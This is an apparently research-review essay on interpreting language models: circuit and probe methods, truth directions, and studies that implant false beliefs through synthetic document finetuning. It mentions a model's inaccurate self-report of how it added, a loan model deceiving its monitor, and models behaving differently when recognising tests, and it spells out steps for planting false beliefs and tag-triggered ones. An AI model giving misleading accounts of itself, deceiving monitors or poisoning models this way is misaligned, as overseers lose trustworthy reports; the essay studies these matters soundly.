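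Which of the two methods a network learned changed sharply with its width and the strength of its attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the input. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel, so one copy could handle pairs that another gets wrong. Two networks may therefore give the same correct answer to every sum by different methods. The probabilities they assign to those answers may still help identify the method, because a Pizza network has a weaker signal when the two numbers are nearly opposite.

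Whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms depends on how finely one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. Of the numbers on a 12-hour dial, for instance, only 2 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. In one Pizza network that adds modulo 59, a group of neurons boosts candidate answers spaced about four apart. Other groups boost candidates with other spacings, and together the groups single out the right answer.

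So a claim about which process a model uses can also be more or less specific. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes this point about stochastic gradient descent, a standard method for training networks. Adam is one specific version of it, and Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still. We may need to distinguish the Clock and Pizza algorithms to know what happens when a group of neurons fails, but not to predict the sums.

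Full-size language models can also use unexpected methods. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at around 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

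Claude's answer matches the schoolbook method, but according to this analysis the method didn't produce it. Claude's explanation isn't necessarily a lie, because Claude may have had no access to its own process and given the usual explanation of how people add. The company should be equally careful if its model refuses a command and explains that the request had no ticket. That explanation may be correct, but it is weak evidence of what caused the refusal.

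### Several explanations of the same network

Quine's challenge returns if several explanations also fit what happens inside the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried two common strategies for discovering a network's algorithm.

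One strategy starts by finding the part of the network that does the work:

1. Remove neurons and connections in every possible combination, and keep each remaining part (a circuit) that still computes XOR perfectly on its own. There were 85.
2. Within each circuit, interpret each neuron as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that matches its activity. Each circuit allowed about 536 complete interpretations on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

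The other strategy starts with an algorithm. For example, XOR can be computed as "$A$ or $B$, but not both" or as "$A$ without $B$, or $B$ without $A$", which have different intermediate steps. The researcher guesses which neurons hold the result of an intermediate step. She then performs an interchange intervention, which means running the network on two inputs, copying the activity of those neurons from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes as it would if the network used that algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found that 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the neurons passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

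As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. This gives some hope for language models, which have to do many things with the same weights, but the result may not carry over from such small networks.

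Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that explanations don't have to be unique if they are good enough for prediction and control. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one. They also suggest requiring an explanation to justify what it leaves out. This seems especially relevant to the 85 circuits, because a circuit that can compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed may not be what computes it in the intact network.

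The company can also ask a less demanding question than Méloux and colleagues did. It only needs to know whether a change to the rule under one wording will carry over to the other, not which algorithm is the one true cause of its model's refusals. If all the explanations that survive testing imply the same answer, the company doesn't need to narrow them down to one.

#### When the translation does the work

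A second objection concerns how researchers match neurons to the steps of an algorithm. On the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. To compare them, researchers need an alignment map, a translation between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the translation, practically any algorithm matches any network that performs the task. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

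1. Different inputs produce different activity in each layer, so the activity still contains enough information to identify the input.
2. For each possible answer, some pattern of activity in that layer would make the network give it.
3. A complicated enough translation can therefore identify the inputs from the activity, work out what the algorithm would answer after an intervention, and choose a pattern of activity that produces this answer.

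The intervention then succeeds because of the translation, regardless of what the network was doing. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With a flexible translation, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

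One reply is to allow only linear translations, which in effect describe the same activity in different coordinates. With that restriction, the match was nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained. Another reply is to test the translation on new material, where one that has only memorised its examples should fail. When Sutter and colleagues found the translation using one set of names and tested it on another, the match was poor. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that questions about implementation are best pursued in connection with generalisation and prediction.

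Linear translations can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made up a grammar rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). They found a linear translation that made a language model appear to have this rule. Swapping the supposed feature between sentences about men and women changed which verb the model preferred. The translation had connected one direction in the network's activity that distinguishes men from women with another that makes plural verbs more likely. Both directions really were in the network, but nothing suggests that the model itself connects them.

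Their second case is the carried 1 in schoolbook addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires carrying and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If a model stores whether to carry, copying "don't carry" from the second sum into the first should turn 91 into 81. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they found a linear translation that made such swaps work well. When they removed the two dimensions of activity that the translation used, accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. This is good evidence that the model never used those dimensions, though not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

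The company therefore needs to test removing the suspected common factor as well as changing it. If the factor normally produces the refusals, removing it should make the model run commands without tickets under both wordings and leave its unrelated abilities intact. If the refusals continue, either the model has a backup way of producing them, or the factor can control the refusals but the model doesn't normally use it for them.

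The company should also avoid pooling the two wordings of the ticket rule when it searches for a circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that models can process examples of the same task by different mechanisms, and that a search over a mixture of such examples can return one circuit that combines the mechanisms. This combined circuit can score about as well as separate ones on the usual measure. It would be safer to find a circuit using only one wording and then test whether it also accounts for refusals under the other.

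### When conformity is enough

For many decisions, it is enough to know that the model conforms to the rule. Suppose the company will keep the model's weights and instructions as they are, and next month's requests will resemble those it has tested, including requests where the ticket rule and its likely rivals call for different responses. The company then needs to know whether the model will refuse, and the forecast is the same whether one mechanism or ten produce the refusals. Looking inside the model would take a lot of work and might not show how many mechanisms there are.

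The process the model uses matters more once the company plans to retrain it under one wording of the rule. Even then, repeating all the tests afterward may take less work than identifying the process beforehand. The company needs to understand the process when it can't repeat all the tests, perhaps because the rule has too many wordings or the model gets updates every day.

The company also needs internal evidence for situations it can't test properly, such as real emergencies, attacks nobody has thought of yet, and cases in which the model might behave differently because it recognises a test. Internal evidence can help even when the rules would produce different behaviour. If removing the model's representation of the word "approved" makes the model ignore tickets altogether, the company should worry, before anyone sends a request that exposes the problem, that the model learned the word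 rule.

Some claims are about the process behind a model's behavior, and no amount of behavior that fits a rule can establish them. For example, to say that the loan model deceived its monitor, an evaluator needs evidence that the model represented the monitor and that this representation influenced what the model wrote.

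## What probes for truth can and cannot tell apart

Researchers who want evidence about what a model represents, such as whether the loan model represented its monitor, often train a probe. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from some of the model's internal activations, without seeing the text itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about. A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true. If it succeeds because the model itself marks statements as true or false, its output could indicate what the model believes.

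### Training a truth probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector for every token. To train a truth probe, researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false and record the vector that one layer produces for the last token of each statement. They then look for a pattern in these vectors that separates the true statements from the false ones. The vectors in this constructed example contain two numbers, while real ones contain thousands.

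| Statement | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | True | (1.2, 2.1) |
| Bhopal is in India. | True | (0.8, 1.9) |
| Paris is in Italy. | False | (−0.9, −2.2) |
| Bhopal is in Peru. | False | (−1.1, −1.8) |

The true statements have an average activation of (1, 2) and the false ones an average of (−1, −2). The line from the false average to the true average runs in the direction (1, 2), which researchers call a truth direction. Suppose "Toronto is in Canada" produces the activation (0.9, 2.3). The probe multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the truth direction and adds the results, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 2.3 × 2 = 5.5. The score is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

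If a probe does well on new statements, the activations contain information that correlates with the labels. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the probe itself creates this pattern by training probes on Llama 3.1 8B with its weights replaced by random ones. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with the trained weights, so the information came from the model's training.

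This doesn't establish that the information is about truth, since the probe in the example might only detect that "Paris" and "France" often occur together. It also doesn't establish that the model uses the information.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for a representation to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

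1. Accuracy: the readings are mostly correct on claims about which the model should have true beliefs.
2. Coherence: the readings are consistent with one another, and the same method works on combinations of sentences, such as two claims joined by "and".
3. Uniformity: the same representation, read in the same way, works across different subjects.
4. Use: the model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, to determine what it outputs.

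Coherence is the standard that directly concerns equivalent formulations. Swapping the two halves of "Paris is in France and Proust was French" shouldn't change the probe's reading, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". A probe that gives "Paris is in France" a high score should give "Paris is not in France" a low one. Use also matters for equivalence, though less directly, because a probe could give matching readings for both wordings of the ticket rule even if the model relied on the representation under only one of them.

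No single standard is enough to show that a probe tracks truth. To test accuracy, researchers need claims whose truth nobody disputes, and for such claims "true" coincides with properties like "true and easy to verify online". They can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, so a probe should not classify both claims as true. But a probe that tracks "believed by most Westerners" could also be roughly coherent.

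To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the representation and look at what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it choose the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

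### Why probes failed on negated sentences

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell reported probes that classified true and false statements with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that the datasets contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they negated a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained partly on other negated sentences. They concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not in general. In response, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on affirmative and negated statements about one topic and found that it also worked on other topics. It remained unclear whether the model had one truth direction or a separate one for each type of statement.

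Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximated each activation $a$ as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and type, and $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true whatever the polarity. The other direction, $t_P$, depends on polarity, because a statement's position along it is $\tau$ times $p$:

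| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | "Paris is in France": +1 | "Paris is in Italy": −1 |
| Negated | "Paris is not in Italy": −1 | "Paris is not in France": +1 |

True statements have higher values than false ones along $t_P$ in the first row and lower values in the second, so negation reverses the order. In both rows, the value matches whether the sentence would be true without the "not". "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" therefore fall on the same side, as they would if $t_P$ only represented that Paris and France belong together.

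A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate the two directions, since $p$ is always +1, so it finds their sum. The activation of a true negated statement differs from the average by $t_G - t_P$, and the probe gives it a score of

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, and reverses true and false if $t_P$ is longer. In the constructed example, suppose $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 2), so the probe's direction is their sum, (1, 2). The true statement "Paris is not in Italy" has the activation (1, −2) and a score of 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe classifies it as false.

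Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from affirmative and negated statements on six topics. In Llama 3 8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of training, $t_P$ had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The general direction also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or", although the training data contained neither. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in Gemma and Mistral models. So a single internal direction can give consistent readings across several kinds of reformulation, but researchers may miss it if their training statements are all of one kind.

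### Layers, instructions and newer models

Bao and colleagues argued that the inconsistency came mostly from the models, not the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four for Llama 3.1 8B and on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. They counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success, so the pattern across models is more informative than the number of successes.

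Results also depend on which layer is probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities ranked the negated ones almost perfectly backwards between layers 4 and 10, but correctly in the middle layers. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. They were about equal at layer 12, and $t_G$ dominated later. This is roughly what the formula above predicts. Bao and colleagues probed their 8B models at layers 12 and 13, so their mixed result for that size may partly reflect the choice of layer.

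Poulis and colleagues also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one without the question. The direction also changed with the difficulty of the claim. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 when the list contained five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was still present. A probe that works on simple negations may therefore fail on an equivalent formulation that takes several steps to see. All their models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

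Results for larger models are mixed. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that a general truth direction in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B perfectly separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated. The same direction had a median AUROC of 0.96 on new statements across 15 further-trained versions of the model. But at a threshold that misclassified only 1% of false statements as true, it typically classified just half of the true ones correctly. The probe is therefore less useful than its AUROC suggests for evaluators who need to be sure about individual statements.

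Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. This is good evidence of uniformity, but it also means a probe trained on facts about the world gives a high reading to "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", so a high reading doesn't show that the model takes a claim to be true of the real world.

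The probes did much worse when Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and then gave it true and false statements. A probe that tracked only truth should have separated the statements as before, while one that tracked what the user expected should have scored the false statements higher. The probes did neither, with an AUROC of about 0.55, close to chance. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, which suggests the narrower probes had missed a more general direction.

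But that general direction may not affect what the model says. When Ying and colleagues changed the model's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Changing them along the general direction slightly lowered its performance. The direction that best meets the standard of uniformity may therefore do poorly on the standard of use.

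A probe's readings can also change when the model plays a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests whether probes track a model's default belief while the model speaks as various personas. One truth probe scored 0.84 on Gemma 3 27B but only 0.625 on the newer Gemma 4 31B. Another, designed for the study, scored at least 0.9 on all three models tested. Cooney (2026) concludes in *Did you lie?* that lie detectors can't yet support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

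### Believing, accepting and knowing what others believe

Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to identify beliefs even when they work. They raise three problems.

Other properties, including "reasonable" and "widely believed by experts", fit the training labels as well as truth does. In research on models trained to play the board game Othello, classifying squares by colour gives very different results from classifying them relative to whose turn it is. A researcher who looks only for her own concept may find something that resembles it and miss the concept the model uses.

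Second, probes can't separate belief from acceptance, which is treating a claim as good enough to act on. A model that only accepted claims would still use them across many subjects and keep them fairly consistent, so its internal states could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. Third, a probe trained in one context would miss the beliefs that a fragmented believer holds in other contexts.

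Researchers can supplement a probe by changing the activations it identifies and by applying it in varied contexts. These additions help with some of the distinctions but not all.

"True" and "widely believed" are the easiest to separate. An evaluator can test the probe on popular misconceptions that the model rejects when asked, such as "Bats are blind". If the probe gives them low scores, it isn't tracking popular opinion. Expert opinion is harder to rule out, because evaluators usually rely on experts for their labels. Facts that hold only within a prompt can help, because experts have no opinion about them. For example, researchers have trained probes to read from a model's activations whether a key is in a chest, in a small world that the prompt describes. The evaluator then has to check that the probe isn't merely detecting what the prompt says, for example by having an unreliable character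 make the claim.

Changing the activations helps to show whether a model uses a representation. In the Othello research, a probe identified the activations for a black piece on one square. When researchers changed them to those for a white piece, the model's moves suited the altered board. But this method can't distinguish belief from acceptance, because both guide action.

Separating belief from acceptance requires varying the stakes and the evidence independently, which the company could do with routine and emergency requests. Suppose it has a probe for whether its model represents "This request has an approved ticket" as true. If the model believes the claim, the reading should vary with the reliability of the ticket record and not change with the emergency. If the reading rises in the emergency while the record stays the same, the probe may be tracking acceptance, unless the model treats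 urgency as evidence of approval.

The same method can reveal some fragmented beliefs, but only if the probe works in every context. Poulis and colleagues found that a single added question can change the truth direction, so a different reading doesn't always mean a different belief. The company could include undisputed statements and their negations in both the routine and the emergency prompts. If the probe classifies these correctly and only the reading for the ticket changes, the model probably represents the ticket differently in the two contexts. If the probe misclassifies the undisputed statements too, the probe has failed, and the company has learned nothing about the model's beliefs.

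This reply accepts much of what Friedman and Duede say, because someone who has only a probe wouldn't know which contexts to try.

### A log of a model's thoughts

A truth probe tests statements a researcher chose in advance. The thought log that Chalmers proposes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* would also include beliefs, goals and other attitudes that nobody thought to look for. For a model playing chess, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a particular queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

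Each entry in a log of a model's beliefs and goals would need to record a whole proposition and the model's attitude towards it. A log of active concepts that contained "kill" and "humans" would fit both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". A log that confused attitudes could record a belief that banks often refuse loans to a certain group as the goal of refusing them. Current probes apply to belief-like states, but it isn't obvious that they apply to goals. They also need training examples with known answers, which are much harder to get outside board games and invented worlds.

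A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. Chalmers suggests recording only the judgements active at a given moment or only the most important attitudes, or letting users search for the attitudes they want. For the form of an entry, he cites David Lewis's 1974 proposal to list the attitude, its degree, the time, and the proposition that a particular sentence expresses in a particular context.

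This format leaves open when two sentences express the same proposition. Chalmers mentions both structured propositions, which consist of concepts, and sets of possible worlds. If the log uses sets of worlds, both wordings of the ticket rule produce the same entry. All logical truths also share a single entry, so the log couldn't record when someone like Watson works out that a complicated sentence is a contradiction. If the log uses structured propositions, it can record this, but wordings with different structures get separate entries.

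The method used to read a model's beliefs can also determine how finely we can distinguish them. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024), who use one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to match them. The output is an entry such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). "Greg lives in Italy" and "Italy is where Greg lives" would presumably produce the same entry, but this format has no obvious way to represent "Greg doesn't live outside Italy".

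For the ticket rule, the company would do better to log each wording separately and combine the entries afterwards. If it combined them from the start, it would have to average two conflicting readings or discard one, and might never find out that they differed.

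## Checking attributions against beliefs that researchers implanted

Evaluators who infer a model's belief from its answers or activations usually have no independent way to check whether they are right. Researchers can partly address this by implanting a belief, that is, by training or prompting a model to accept a false claim. They then know which belief they tried to implant, and they can compare the model with an unaltered copy and see how far the claim affects answers to questions that don't mention it.

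Researchers who implant a claim in a model still don't know whether the model ended up believing it. As Smith and colleagues point out, checking for an implanted belief takes essentially the same methods as checking for any other. The model may be playing a role, or it may act on the claim in some contexts and not in others. Implanted beliefs are therefore most useful for comparing tests. If researchers implant the same claim in two models by different methods, and one test distinguishes the models while another doesn't, they learn something about both tests.

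### How researchers implant a belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of implanting false claims, mostly in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The most successful was synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on generated documents written as if the claim were true. It works as follows:

1. Start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. This "universe context" includes background, supporting evidence and some consequences.
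2. Have another language model list kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles. It then thinks up specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them.
3. Put the same short tag in front of every document, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Train the model to predict the text of the documents and web pages, but not the tag itself.

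Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim. The tag and the web pages are included because SDF otherwise makes a model bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. The model learns to bring up the claim mainly when the tag is present.

The second method was prompting. Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and Slocum and colleagues used the one that worked best. The third was mechanistic editing, the kind of direct change to selected weights that made a model generate text placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

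They implanted 24 false claims in four classes. The cutoff in the table is the date when the model's training data ends.

| Class | Claims | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | In 2022 the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf | Training data about a recent event |
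| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing in the training data |

A claim's plausibility, measured by the probability that the original model gave to the false answer, explained about 60% of the variation in SDF's success on most measures. Belief in a claim typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and additional documents helped most with egregious claims.

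### How far one claim should spread

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They measure it with tests of generality, robustness and internal representation. Generality is the most relevant to how finely to attribute beliefs. A model that believes bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, should apply that belief to related questions as well as repeat the number.

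| Kind of test | Example | What the belief should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | The temperature that the program sets |
| Causal implication | Advise a commercial bakery on heat safety | How hot the advice assumes the ovens are |
| Rough estimate | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment | How quickly ovens wear out |

SDF and prompting both produced models that used the implanted claims in all three kinds of test, although the models used egregious claims less reliably in practical tasks. Mechanistic editing mostly failed. Some claims affected answers on distant topics. For example, a belief about gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. SDF models gave the false answer as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, the only language the documents were written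 in. Goldman and colleagues found much weaker transfer between languages for natural facts, perhaps because those facts appear in far fewer documents.

Slocum and colleagues had Claude judge whether each response fitted the false account or the true one, and they left out responses that Claude found ambiguous. A model that gives mostly ambiguous responses can therefore score as high as one that applies the false claim every time. The original model also scored high on after-cutoff claims, even before the implanting, because Slocum and colleagues had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version often seemed more likely. High scores on after-cutoff claims are therefore weak evidence that the implanting worked.

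### Scrutiny, pretence and probes

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. SDF models mostly kept their beliefs, except for some egregious ones, whereas prompted models often gave theirs up. One false claim was that in 2022 Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections. Given the first instruction, the prompted model correctly said that voters had defeated the amendment, but the SDF model still said that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

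More reasoning made almost no difference. Qwen3-32B abandoned its implanted beliefs in at most about 10% of cases, even with as many as 1,200 tokens of critical thinking. A web search that returned the true account had a much larger effect. But a search that returned the false account also led the original model to accept most kinds of claim, so the drop in implanted beliefs mostly reflects how readily these models defer to documents in the prompt.

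Slocum and colleagues also compared SDF with pretending. A model told to pretend a claim was true did well on direct questions but poorly when asked to scrutinise its own reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model on conversations whose system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the claims. Merely labelling the training documents as false had little effect except on egregious claims. Models like these are useful for checking whether an evaluator's own test can distinguish belief from role-play.

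Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on unrelated statements. After both SDF and prompting, it classified all but the most egregious implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Prompted models often abandoned their claims under pressure, so the probe classifying a claim as true is not enough to establish that a model deeply believes it.

A stricter test looks for any single direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on these and 20 ordinary subjects, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed all of the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff ones. The model may still believe a claim that was caught, because the generated documents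 often present their claims as surprising and the probe partly relied on features that respond to how normal something is.

### A described world or a single sentence

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) implants a whole described world, while a model edit implants a single claim. To make the comparison fairer, Slocum and colleagues broke each universe context, the description of the false world, into single-sentence claims and edited in all of them. The edits often established one aspect or consequence of the false account without changing the others, and more rewordings of each sentence didn't reliably help.

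They attribute much of the difficulty to a trade-off in how much context each edit includes. An edit such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't specify which amendment, so the model can't connect it with the other edits. If the edit includes enough context to identify the amendment, the model may attach the new information to the context instead of to the subject. A list of edits that covers every sentence of an account can therefore still leave the model unable to put the sentences together.

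Slocum and colleagues also varied the range of documents while keeping their number at 40,000. In the least varied set, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. A model trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as one trained on many kinds of documents, but much worse on tests of how well the claim fitted into its wider picture of the world. An evaluator who asked both models the same direct question in fifty wordings might therefore see no difference between them. A coarse attribution usually implies both that a model will answer consistently across paraphrases and that it will apply the claim to its consequences, but a model can do the first without the second.

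The varied documents may have helped partly by stating more of the consequences. One model learned that traders unconsciously favour prices in Fibonacci ratios. When a user asked which courses a finance degree should require, it recommended psychology and neuroscience, citing an invented researcher and a 23% improvement in predictions, both taken from the universe context. This is good evidence that the described world affects advice on a related subject, but weaker evidence that the model inferred anything from the claim about traders. Researchers could test the model on consequences that appear in none of the training documents. They can search every document used to implant a belief, which is rarely possible for a belief from ordinary training.

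The described world also includes more than the headline claim. In the cake example, professionals use frozen butter and add a quarter cup of vanilla extract, olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter. The judge compares a response with the whole account, so its score is mainly evidence that the model goes along with that account. To show that the model believes the claim about temperature specifically, an evaluator would need to score that claim separately from the other details.

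### The model with two laws of gravity

Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter, but under the implanted inverse-cube law it would cut the force to an eighth. The SDF model with this belief uses the inverse-cube law when it solves physics problems, but correctly calls the law false when asked to criticise a text that states it.

At least three descriptions can be made to fit what Slocum and colleagues observed. One is that the model believes the inverse-cube law, but the request for criticism interferes with how it applies that belief. Another is that it believes the real law and has only learned a habit of writing the wrong formula. A third is that its beliefs are fragmented, with one belief state for solving problems and another for criticising texts. Choosing between these descriptions takes new cases.

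In one such case, an invented planet takes a year to circle its star, and the model has to work out how long a second planet takes if it is four times as far out. For a circular orbit of radius $r$ and speed $v$, gravity has to supply an acceleration of $v^2/r$. Under the inverse-cube law, $v^2/r$ is proportional to $1/r^3$, so $v$ is proportional to $1/r$. The time for one orbit is $2\pi r/v$, so it is proportional to $r^2$, and the second planet takes 16 years. Under the real inverse-square law, the time is proportional to $r^{3/2}$, which gives 8 years. The model can't have memorised the answer because the planets are invented, and the question doesn't mention the formula for the force.

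| New test | Believes the inverse-cube law | Believes the real law, with a habit | Two fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the second planet's orbital period | 16 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| Criticise a text that states the real law | Calls the real law false | Accepts the real law | Accepts the real law |
| Solve a force problem in which a mistake could hurt someone | Uses the inverse cube | Uses the real law | Uses the inverse cube |

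The last row assumes that the model wants to avoid harm and that raising the stakes doesn't itself make the model use the other fragment. Slocum and colleagues ran this kind of test on other claims. When a false answer would cause harm, a model that was only pretending to believe the claims gave up subtle and before-cutoff ones far more often than the SDF models did.

The criticism task alone doesn't refute the first description, because a request to find the error in a text is itself evidence against what the text claims. Suppose the model is 90% confident of the inverse-cube law and 99% confident of each of four other claims in the text, and that its errors about them would be independent. If it learns that exactly one of the five is false, the probability that the law is the false one becomes

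$$\frac{0.1/0.9}{0.1/0.9 + 4 \times 0.01/0.99} \approx 0.73.$$

A model that believes the law fairly firmly should therefore still name it as the likely error. A fairer test would ask whether the text contains any errors, without saying that it does. The same reasoning makes the original test a demanding one, and SDF models usually passed it for the more plausible implanted beliefs, failing to find the falsehood even when told to look for it.

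Another result makes the first description less likely for egregious claims in general. When Slocum and colleagues showed SDF models complete accounts of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely to be true, the models didn't reliably favour the false account of an egregious claim. That question doesn't presuppose that either account contains the error. Fragmentation fits the gravity results better than simple belief does, but so far it mostly redescribes them. It would be better supported if the model gave 16 years for the second planet and still accepted the real law when criticising a text.

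### A belief that depends on a tag in the prompt

SDF needs a new round of training for every set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that believes any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about many false claims, each document preceded by its claim inside the tag. They then put new claims in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot. They call this method prompt-conditioned SDF. They use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believed the claim.

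Their belief rate is the share of responses in which the model acts on the claim without ever mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about new claims from the same generator as the training claims, the rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. For claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000.

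The tested claims weren't in the training data, so the weights acquired a general tendency to treat the contents of the tag as true. If the model believes, for example, that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, it does so only in a conversation where the tag contains that claim.

The belief rate counts responses that act on a claim without citing its source, so a model can often act on a claim and still have a low belief rate. In one set of tests, the original model acted on the tagged claim in 30% of responses, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. With the larger Qwen3.6-27B, training brought the share of responses that acted on the claim to about 90%, but the share that did so without citing the prompt never exceeded 20%. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that this model was mostly following the tag. Such a model may have accepted the claim as something to work with, which Friedman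 and Duede distinguish from believing it.

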